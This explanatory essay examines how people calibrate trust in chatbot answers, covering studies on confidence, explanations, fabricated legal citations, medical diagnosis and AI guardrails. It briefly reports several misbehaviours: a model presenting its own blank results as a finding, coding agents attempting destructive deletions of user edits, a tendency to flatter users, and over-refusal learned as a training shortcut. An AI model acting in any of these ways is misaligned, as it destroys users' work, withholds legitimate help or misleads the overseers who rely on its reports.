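Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence departs from accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

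ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a user gives ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, then gives ten more a 60% chance and five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1. Each group contains half of the answers, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. The measure ignores the direction of the gaps, so someone too doubtful can score as badly as someone too trusting.

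The other measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The user above has 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which make 99 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 30 pairs, and the two tie in 49, so her AUC is (30 + 24.5) ÷ 99, or about 0.55.

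If she lowered her ratings to 60% and 50%, her calibration error would fall to zero, but her AUC would stay at 0.55. She would know how much to trust the chatbot overall but would still have little idea which answers to check.

| Model | Measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
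| | AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| | AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| | AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. The explanations therefore left out useful information about which answers were doubtful.

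The evidence that readers trusted the answers too much overall is strong for the multiple-choice questions but weaker for trivia, where the readers' calibration error was only slightly larger than the model's. The choice of questions probably also made readers look more overconfident. Someone who expects GPT-4o mini to get 85% of trivia questions right is well calibrated for ordinary trivia but looks overconfident on a set where it gets 63%. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because it depends on how readers ranked the answers within the set.

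Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better. Those who expected to get more than half of the questions on a topic right had an AUC of 0.600 for GPT-3.5's answers, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants, who were not experts, also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's reply, and gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model (33% against 39% of those questions).

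### Longer answers and more confident wording

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers in three lengths and with three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. Readers had the most confidence in the long explanations, less in the short ones, and the least in the bare statements.

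The longer explanations did not help participants judge whether an answer was right. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, with moderate statistical evidence of no real difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that readers processed the text shallowly and treated length as a sign of quality. That seems right, though a long explanation can also help someone who knows the subject find a mistake, and few of these participants knew the subject.

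Readers responded even more strongly to the wording. They were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still in those that began "I am not sure". In this experiment the wording did not reflect the models' actual confidence, because the researchers had instructed the models to write all three versions. But if people respond to such phrases, developers could use them to tell readers which answers are doubtful.

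The researchers tested this by simulation, using only the existing ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the last column of the table shows, readers' calibration improved for all three models, and the gap between their AUC and the model's own shrank by about a third to two-thirds.

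These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained. Another experiment with 81 people, in which the models reworded their ordinary explanations, gave similar results. These data don't show what happens when a person uses a chatbot with matched wording for weeks and learns how often its "somewhat sure" answers are right.

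Better calibration also didn't help participants answer more questions correctly. They could see that a reply was doubtful but didn't know the right answer. Outside an experiment, they could have looked it up.

### Whether the remedy suits newer models

All three models are now old, and later studies bear on parts of the argument, including whether newer models' confidence is reliable enough to pass on to users. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, and several did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing.

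Both papers test the confidence that models state when asked, which is usually less accurate than the token probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. Users also can't easily look up how well calibrated a model is. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave calibration results, but the reports on major recent models don't.

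Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their probabilities warrant. One is that people prefer detailed, convincing explanations when they rate answers for post-training. The other is that once an answer is in the context window, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. The second reason fits a later finding in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) that models were worse calibrated about their own answers than about answers that came from the user. A tendency to flatter users would, alone, have made calibration worse for the user's answers.

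How a product shows uncertainty also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found in an experiment that marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Showing uncertainty for relations within the answer led them to click fewer links and run fewer searches. Some people apparently treated the marks as a substitute for checking. Stating uncertainty in a plain sentence at the start of an answer may avoid this problem, but the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues could not test that because it did not measure whether people checked anything.

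### When the model gives its reasons

The reasoning given for an answer should be a better cue than the answer's length, since a bad argument may reveal that the answer is wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They chose high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve most of the problems. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

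Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answers. Another also saw R1's reasoning trace (its written intermediate steps), and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the leading companies show their users. The other two saw explanations that a second model wrote afterwards, giving either the case for the answer or the arguments for and against it.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
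|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| The case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell whether it is right. Their table supports the second claim better than the first. People who read reasoning traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, and nearly the same share of wrong ones. The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

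Acceptance of wrong answers was less than four percentage points higher with the one-sided case and seven points lower with arguments on both sides. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so both differences could easily be chance, and the paper's main text gives no significance tests. The safest reading is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever kind of explanation they saw, even though they had money at stake.

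Participants were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When they said that a reasoning trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although only half of the answers in the study were right, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were correct. An explanation that seemed confused was thus a better cue to whether the answer was right than one that seemed clear, perhaps because R1's traces tend to be rambling when the problem is too hard for it.

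### What one right answer suggests about the next

People also judge an answer by what the tool has done before. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

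For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimates. This was reasonable, since a right answer about a sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. It also predicted that getting an easy question right would hardly affect expectations for a hard one, but getting it wrong would lower them.

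This is a sensible way to judge a person. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add, because people learn addition on the way to calculus. An LLM's abilities depend on its training text and on how it represents that text, so they need not come in the same order. In some cases in the survey, people raised their estimates after Llama 2 gave a right answer, and the model then failed. It worked out how much of a rise in income a household would spend but got a line of arithmetic wrong. It kept track of which football player was in which position, then failed at an almost identical problem. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on, then failed to pick out which of two short stories described something clearly wrong.

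Because of such gaps, a more capable model can serve its users worse. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The first model's user soon learns to ask it only for arithmetic, and it answers all ten of her questions correctly. A user who sees the second model solve hard problems trusts it with all mathematics. If she asks it ten questions in each of the three subjects, it gets 20 out of 30 right.

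To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight LLMs on how well people's expectations matched what the models could do, varying how heavily the model's mistakes counted. When a mistake counted no more than a missed opportunity, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569. When mistakes counted so heavily that a person should use the model only if at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last, but only slightly, scoring 0.379 against the top model's 0.392. The expectations in this part of the study also came from the small language model's predictions rather than from people deciding when to use an LLM.

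The models studied here are also old, but newer models still have uneven abilities. GPT-6 Astra excels at very hard mathematics, yet it reported its own blank results as a finding. People seem slow to give up the assumption that an AI that is good at one thing will be good at others. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected this of an AI agent even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

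People do learn from a tool's mistakes when they see enough of them. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five attempts failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

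Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had seen, and who cared only about her average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The real bids also fell, but by only 6 cents rather than 20. They started well below 45 cents, which looks like caution rather than overtrust. Participants may have bid low partly because they had to write their own prompts and doubted that they could do it well.

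Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The bids averaged 23 and 25 cents respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. So people did not clearly penalise the tool for failing on easy diagrams while getting hard ones right, a pattern no person would show. The participants, though, saw ten results arranged by difficulty, followed by a summary of how many had failed. Chatbot users get no such summary, and if they don't check the answers, they may never find out which ones were wrong.

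### Voice, first-person wording and a friendly manner

Some products speak their answers aloud, refer to themselves as "I" and use a friendly tone. These features have no bearing on whether an answer is right. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, except that some began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system found". Some people also heard the answers read by a computer-generated voice.

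People who heard the voice rated the answers as somewhat more accurate. The word "I" had no consistent effect on perceived accuracy, raising it for answers about medications and lowering it for answers about careers. Neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or had a general effect on whether they said they would check the answer elsewhere.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 1,485 of the same participants, found that the voice raised perceived accuracy in all four generations compared. Gen Z rated the answers as less accurate than older people did. Because the analysis uses the same data, it doesn't independently confirm the effect.

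The largest experiment on humanlike chatbot behavior found no overall effect on trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version had a first name, used emojis and informal language, varied how quickly it replied, and expressed warmth and curiosity about the user. People rated this version as more humanlike than a plain one with a robot icon, and they wrote more to it. But in a game with real rewards, they entrusted it with almost the same number of points as the plain one.

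The researchers note that users did not find the humanlike version more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not trust it more. Brazilians reported more trust in the humanlike version, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the humanlike designs, but these differences are only hints because each version had about 100 participants per country. Handing over points in a game is also quite different from believing a factual claim, and the participants were not asking about practical matters such as a medicine or a debt.

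Correlational studies give a more worrying impression. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found across more than 2,000 interactions that people trusted an LLM more if they perceived it as warm, competent, or understanding of their point of view. But people may describe a chatbot as warm because they already like and trust it. The study by Cohn and colleagues shows that correlational and experimental results can differ. Participants who found the system more humanlike also found it more trustworthy, but adding a voice made it seem more humanlike without raising its trustworthiness rating.

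### Whether it is reasonable to trust fluent answers

Faulting people for believing fluent answers may seem unfair if the system that writes them is usually right. Philosophers and psychologists have made a similar case for processing fluency in general, meaning the ease with which a person takes in a statement. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* uses Bayes' theorem to argue that this ease is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements the person has encountered are true.

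The same theorem shows what fluency can add in the case of a chatbot:

odds that a fluent answer is right = odds that any answer is right × (share of right answers that are fluent ÷ share of wrong answers that are fluent)

In an invented example, half of the people who offer tax advice know the subject. If 80% of those who know it can write fluently about it, but only 40% of the others can, fluency raises the chance that the advice comes from someone who knows the subject from 50% to 67%. Fluency is a useful cue here because people who don't know the subject tend to write about it less fluently. A hypothetical model is right 95% of the time and writes 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones fluently. For this model, fluency raises the probability that an answer is right from 95% to about 95.05%.

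A user of this model who is 95% confident in its answers is perfectly calibrated, and she has no reason to check an answer that settles an argument about a film. Between 37% and 50% of the answers in the experiments above were wrong, so those results are little guide to how often her trust would be misplaced, and the defence of fluent answers succeeds in that respect. But her confidence rests on the model's record, and good prose gives her almost no further evidence that an answer is right. Over 1,000 questions she will receive about 50 wrong answers, nearly all of them well written, and if some are about the dose of a medicine, the model's record alone isn't enough reason to skip checking.

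A model's good overall record does not apply equally to every question. Suppose nine in ten of a user's questions are about well-known facts, which the model gets right 99% of the time, and the rest are about obscure ones, which it gets right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still about 95%. If she applies that figure to an obscure question, she is 35 percentage points too confident, and the answer will read as smoothly as the others.

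## Whether people trust these tools too much in practice

Most people sound wary of AI in opinion polls. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, describes them as "deeply skeptical" of it. According to a summary in the trade publication Search Engine Journal, *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expect a positive one. Yet 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question differently. The most common use is searching for information (42% of adults), and 20% use chatbots for medical advice.

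The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports similar results from a poll of 1,330 US citizens. In that poll, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 17% expected a positive one, but 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month.

Survey totals like these only partly support the conclusion that the same people distrust AI and use it anyway. The 49% who use chatbots and the 40% who expect harm in Pew's survey could be entirely different people. The Annenberg groups must overlap, because 67% and 42% add up to 109%, so at least 9% of citizens both used AI and expected it to do harm. Among Pew's respondents under 30, 66% use chatbots and 48% expect harm to society, so at least 14% of that age group do both. The real overlaps are probably larger.

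People who doubt chatbots' accuracy are more likely to avoid them. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 45% said they don't trust them to give accurate information. A poll of the whole population therefore probably understates how much users trust the answers.

People's opinions about what AI will do to society don't show how accurate they think it is, since someone may expect AI to destroy jobs precisely because it works so well. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two. The University of Melbourne team, with funding from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 54% were wary of trusting AI systems, but people had more confidence in AI's technical ability to give helpful output than in its safety, security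 or ethical use. In 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in late 2022, the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%, while trust in AI had fallen in most of those countries.

### How often people check

Being wary of AI does not seem to make people use it carefully. Two in three employees in the 47-country study reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Only half of the students regularly engaged critically with AI tools and their output, and four in five said they put less effort into their studies because they could rely on AI.

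These are worrying answers, but the two-thirds figure is a share of people rather than of answers, and it doesn't show what they left unchecked. Nobody should check everything. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

chance that the answer is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and checking an answer takes five minutes. If an error in an internal email would take 20 minutes to fix, the expected loss from not checking is one minute, so the check isn't worth it. If an error in a contract would create 100 hours of work, the expected loss is five hours, and skipping the check is reckless. People who check only when the expected loss is greater than the time a check takes will still make some mistakes because of AI, so the mistakes employees admit to don't prove overreliance. Better evidence would be a person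 skipping a quick check when a lot was at stake.

Gillespie and colleagues also modelled how often employees use AI and how critically they engage with it. Trust hardly affected how often they used it, with a coefficient of 0.05 against 0.46 for AI literacy. In the model of critical engagement, trust had a coefficient of −0.24, which means that more trusting employees scrutinised AI less. This may be why we can learn so little about overreliance from the polls. People use these tools whether or not they trust them, and trust makes more difference to how they treat the answers. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they can't tell whether trust made people careless or whether people who seldom check never find a reason to lose trust.

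AI literacy and careless use can also go together. Employees with AI training reported more complacent or inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%), even after researchers controlled for how often they used AI. But they were also more likely to engage critically with it most of the time or always (53% against 40%). The same employee may well check AI output carefully for one task and use it unread for another.

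All of this evidence is self-reported. Pew measured behaviour more directly in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. People who saw an AI summary above their search results clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time, compared with 15% when there was no summary. This fits the Ipsos finding that only a quarter of ChatGPT users say they click through to its sources. But clicking is only one way to check an answer, and many searches are too trivial to need checking. Some of the gap may also be because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

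### Invented citations in court

Lawyers' filings are a much better test. Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, the stakes are high, and finding out whether a cited case exists usually takes a minute or two. If a lawyer skips that check, the opposing side has a strong incentive to notice, and the judge may write a decision about it.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline. The plaintiff's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's motion to dismiss, and the reply cited court decisions that did not exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for flow and grammar, without looking up any of the cases. Two weeks later, in March 2023, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cited cases.

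When the court ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes the flaws in one of them, a supposed appeals court ruling called Varghese. Its docket number belonged to a different case. It began with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switched to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight. Judge P. Kevin Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made clear that he would have seen the matter very differently if they had admitted the error in March.

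Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's (2026) profile of him, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Of these, 1,390 were from 2026, more than from all earlier years together. The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 cases by that date and would end with about 200 at that pace.

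Part of the fall may reflect a delay in recording, because the database seems to pick up many cases late. Its total grew by 879 between mid-May and late November, while the quarterly counts imply about 700 for that period. The fall also doesn't show that people have become more careful. Charlotin attributes it largely to better models, and a user who never checks will file fewer invented cases if the model invents fewer. Bryan Garner, who writes on legal language for the ABA Journal, says that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem of invented cases persisted despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

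Charlotin's database also includes non-lawyers who represented themselves, such as a man in Western Australia whose 2023 appeal cited authorities that did not exist. They have no professional duty to know how to look up a case, and some of them may have no help at all without a chatbot.

It is harder to tell how common such filings are, because the database misses every invented case that nobody noticed, or that a judge ignored or let a lawyer quietly correct. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, found over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and reported that the number was growing each year. But Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

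A much larger study supports him. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective in every year, including those before ChatGPT, which suggests that lawyers were already checking citations poorly.

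AI may still have added some errors. If a million filings had ten citations each, and 600,000 of those citations were defective, adding five invented citations to each of 2,000 filings would raise the defective share only from 6.0% to 6.1%, which is nowhere near a spike. The study also counts wrong page numbers as defects, though these may do little harm because the reader can still find the case, which is impossible if the case was invented. The study is therefore good evidence that invented citations are a small part of all citation errors, but it can't show how often people who use AI for legal research fail to check it, because that would require knowing how many filings involved AI.

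### What the lawyers believed about the tool

ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that Schwartz told the court he had heard of a new site and "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine". His firm's subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, so such a site would have been what he needed. In 2025, 45% of Americans had a similar picture of chatbots, saying that they look up exact answers in a database.

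Schwartz searched for the full text of Varghese and couldn't find it. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must be "finding that case somewhere", and that perhaps it was unpublished or difficult to access. This is a natural conclusion for someone who believes that the program retrieves documents, since a search engine can return something that is hard to find elsewhere but not something that was never written. His mistaken idea of the tool therefore led him to treat evidence that the case was fabricated as a sign that his own access was limited.

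It is unclear how far to believe Schwartz's account. Castel found that Schwartz had consciously avoided the truth, and did not believe his claim to have misunderstood a standard abbreviation in the citations. LoDuca's part can be explained without a theory about AI. He trusted a colleague of more than 25 years, and it never occurred to him that the cases were bogus.

Lawyers' later explanations show the same mixture. In September 2025, 404 Media published *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a selection of explanations from court records that reporters had found using Charlotin's database. Some described clear cases of overtrust. A California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000 said he had not been aware that generative AI frequently fabricates legal sources. A New York lawyer said he had no idea that such tools could invent cases.

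Others had been in a hurry. An Indiana lawyer blamed a three-day deadline, and lawyers in Michigan said they failed to finish their checking procedure after their internet connection went down shortly before midnight. They evidently knew that AI output needs checking, so they overrelied on AI without overtrusting it much. Most often, though, the lawyers blamed an assistant, a clerk or a contractor, and several said they hadn't known the person had used AI.

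A lawyer in Washington, DC had used an AI tool from the legal publisher Lexis since the previous summer without a problem. He ignored its warning to double-check citations because it had worked well for him so far. This is perhaps the hardest kind of overtrust to prevent, because the trust is usually justified.

A Louisiana lawyer thought she had verified her citations, but she had checked them with an AI-assisted version of Westlaw, a legal database. She was right that it looks things up, but legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

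These accounts are not a fair sample, because all of the lawyers had been caught. They also had licences to protect, and pleading ignorance of a new technology sounds better than admitting they didn't bother to check. That plea was harder to believe by 2025, more than two years after the Mata sanctions. The records establish that lawyers skipped an easy check with a lot at stake, but they are weaker evidence of what the lawyers really thought.

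### When people get too little from AI

Research on medical diagnosis suggests that people trust these tools too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored how well each physician listed possible diagnoses, weighed the evidence for and against them and chose the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it gained only 2 of the 18 points it could have added.

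Some of that gap has causes other than trust. The researchers had carefully written the prompt that GPT-4 received when it worked alone, while the physicians had to think of their own. A written case also leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts were worth recording.

*A.I. Chatbots Defeated Doctors at Diagnosing Illness* (Kolata, 2024), a New York Times report, describes what the researchers saw when they read the physicians' conversations with GPT-4. Many physicians treated the model like a search engine and asked it narrow questions, and only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case. When its answer differed from a diagnosis they had already made, they tended to stay with their own. The problems were a failure to ask for what the model does well and a reluctance to accept it, and only the reluctance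 is undertrust in the strict sense.

A different way of working recovered much of the loss. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised version of GPT assessed each case independently. The software then wrote a comparison of the two assessments, commenting on each point of agreement and disagreement. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% for those with only conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, so this time the clinicians gained 10 or 7 of the 15 available points. They no longer had to decide what to ask, and they couldn't overlook a disagreement, though they could still reject the AI's view.

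In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong in a described medical situation and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions directly, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than a control group who used whatever method they liked, such as a search engine.

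Distrust was probably not the main reason. Many participants left out symptoms that the model needed. In most conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but often along with irrelevant ones, and participants had trouble telling which to take seriously. People who can't tell good suggestions from bad will accept some bad ones and reject some good ones, however much they trust the tool. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, and newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details.

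As AI systems improve, ignoring their advice does more harm. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. So the system would have been right where an average physician in the study was wrong in at least 47% of the hard cases and 33% of the typical ones, while the reverse could have happened in at most 17% and 20%. A physician who always preferred their own diagnosis to the system's would therefore do their patients a disservice, at least on cases like these.

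But the study compared physicians with the system and did not observe physicians using it. If physicians used it the way those in the 2024 trial used GPT-4, they would lose most of the benefit. If they accepted everything it said, they would accept a wrong diagnosis in about a fifth of cases.

### How distrust and reliance go together

Someone who distrusts AI in general can still rely on a particular answer, because general distrust doesn't help her identify which answers are wrong. Suppose she thinks, correctly, that a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong. She asks it about a tenant's notice period and gets a clear paragraph with a plausible figure. Nothing about the answer suggests that it is wrong. She can check every answer, stop using the chatbot, or accept this one unchecked. If she is busy, she will probably accept it, even though she would still tell a pollster that AI makes too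 many mistakes.

The person who decides whether to check the output also isn't always the one affected by the errors. An employee saves ten minutes by not reading a summary, while the client or a colleague deals with the mistakes in it. In such cases people may rely on AI more than the job warrants even though they judge its accuracy quite well, and teaching them about its accuracy would not help.

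Misunderstanding what an LLM is can lead people to trust it both too much and too little. Lin describes opposite errors. Dismissing LLMs as autocomplete mostly leads people to expect too little of them, while taking them for minds leads people to expect too much.

Thinking of a chatbot as a search engine seems to do the most damage, through both overtrust and underuse. Schwartz thought ChatGPT retrieved cases, so he trusted its citations, which are arbitrary facts of the kind that a model without a search tool often gets wrong. Many of the physicians used GPT-4 as if it retrieved medical facts, so they didn't ask it to reason about a whole case, which it did better than they did. The same lawyer could easily make both mistakes, by copying ten citations without checking them and never asking the chatbot for the weakest point in the argument.

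This explanation fits the evidence, but it isn't proven. The physicians may have asked short questions out of habit, and doctors were slow to accept advice from computers long before chatbots existed. Still, the explanation helps show why a single survey question about trust is a poor guide to what people will do. Someone might trust about half of a chatbot's answers, which could be the right proportion overall, but trust the ones that are wrong.

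## What a guardrail is and what each kind can guarantee

A programmer who doesn't want a photo manager to delete anything can leave out the delete function, or write a line of code that rejects every deletion. The computer runs that line the same way on every command.

Someone who types "never delete anything" into an AI agent is also giving a computer a rule, so it is natural to expect the same result. This is even more natural for the third of Americans who think chatbots learned to write from rules that programmers wrote. The agent will probably reply that it won't delete anything. That reply is only more text, even though it sounds like confirmation that a setting has been switched on.

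The word "guardrail" encourages this expectation. In *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer from IBM, Krantz and Jonker (2025) compare AI guardrails to highway barriers, which stop a car whether or not the driver is paying attention. But their definition also covers cleaned-up training data, fine-tuning, content filters, access controls and company policy, and few of these would stop anything the way a highway barrier does. Ftrain's *The Three Sacred Guardrails of AI* applies the word even more broadly, to working habits for software developers, such as "Expect nonsense."

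A customer therefore learns very little from hearing that a product "has guardrails." People use the word for four main things, which differ in what happens when the model writes something it shouldn't.

| Kind of guardrail | What "never delete anything" becomes | If the model writes a delete command anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Changes to the weights that make deletion less likely | The command runs |
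| Instruction in the context window | One sentence among many | The command runs |
| Filter | A check on each message or command | The command runs if the filter misses it |
| Enforced control | A permission that the agent lacks | The operating system returns an error and the file stays |

### Behaviour trained into the model

Developers can make a model cautious by rewarding caution during training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this for a coding agent. Earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. On a test of whether models preserve such edits and avoid destructive actions, the new model scored 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the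 previous version and 0.66 for the oldest version in the comparison, according to figures reproduced by the website OwnYourAI.

This kind of guardrail applies wherever people use the model, and it protects those who never thought to write a rule. It makes deletions rarer but can't guarantee that any particular one won't happen. It is likely to be weakest in situations unlike those in training, so a model that has learned to respect a user's edits may be less careful with an old backup. Dangerous requests can also sound harmless, as in OpenAI's examples "clean the folder" and "reset the branch", either of which can lead an agent to run a command that destroys work.

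Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) warn in *IH-Challenge* that a model trained to prioritize some instructions over others may learn to refuse too much as a shortcut. An agent that refuses every request to tidy a folder deletes nothing, but nobody would want to use it. Users also can't retrain a model for their own laptop, so in practice those who want a particular rule write it as an instruction.

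### Instructions in the context window

A written rule can be in the system prompt, the user's message or a file the agent reads at startup. In any of these places, it only shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next, like any other text in the context window.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a full disk. To use invented numbers, the probability that its next command is a deletion might be 90% without any rule and 0.5% with "never delete anything" in its context window. Nothing in the sampling step compares the chosen command with the rule, so the word "never" can make a deletion very improbable but not impossible.

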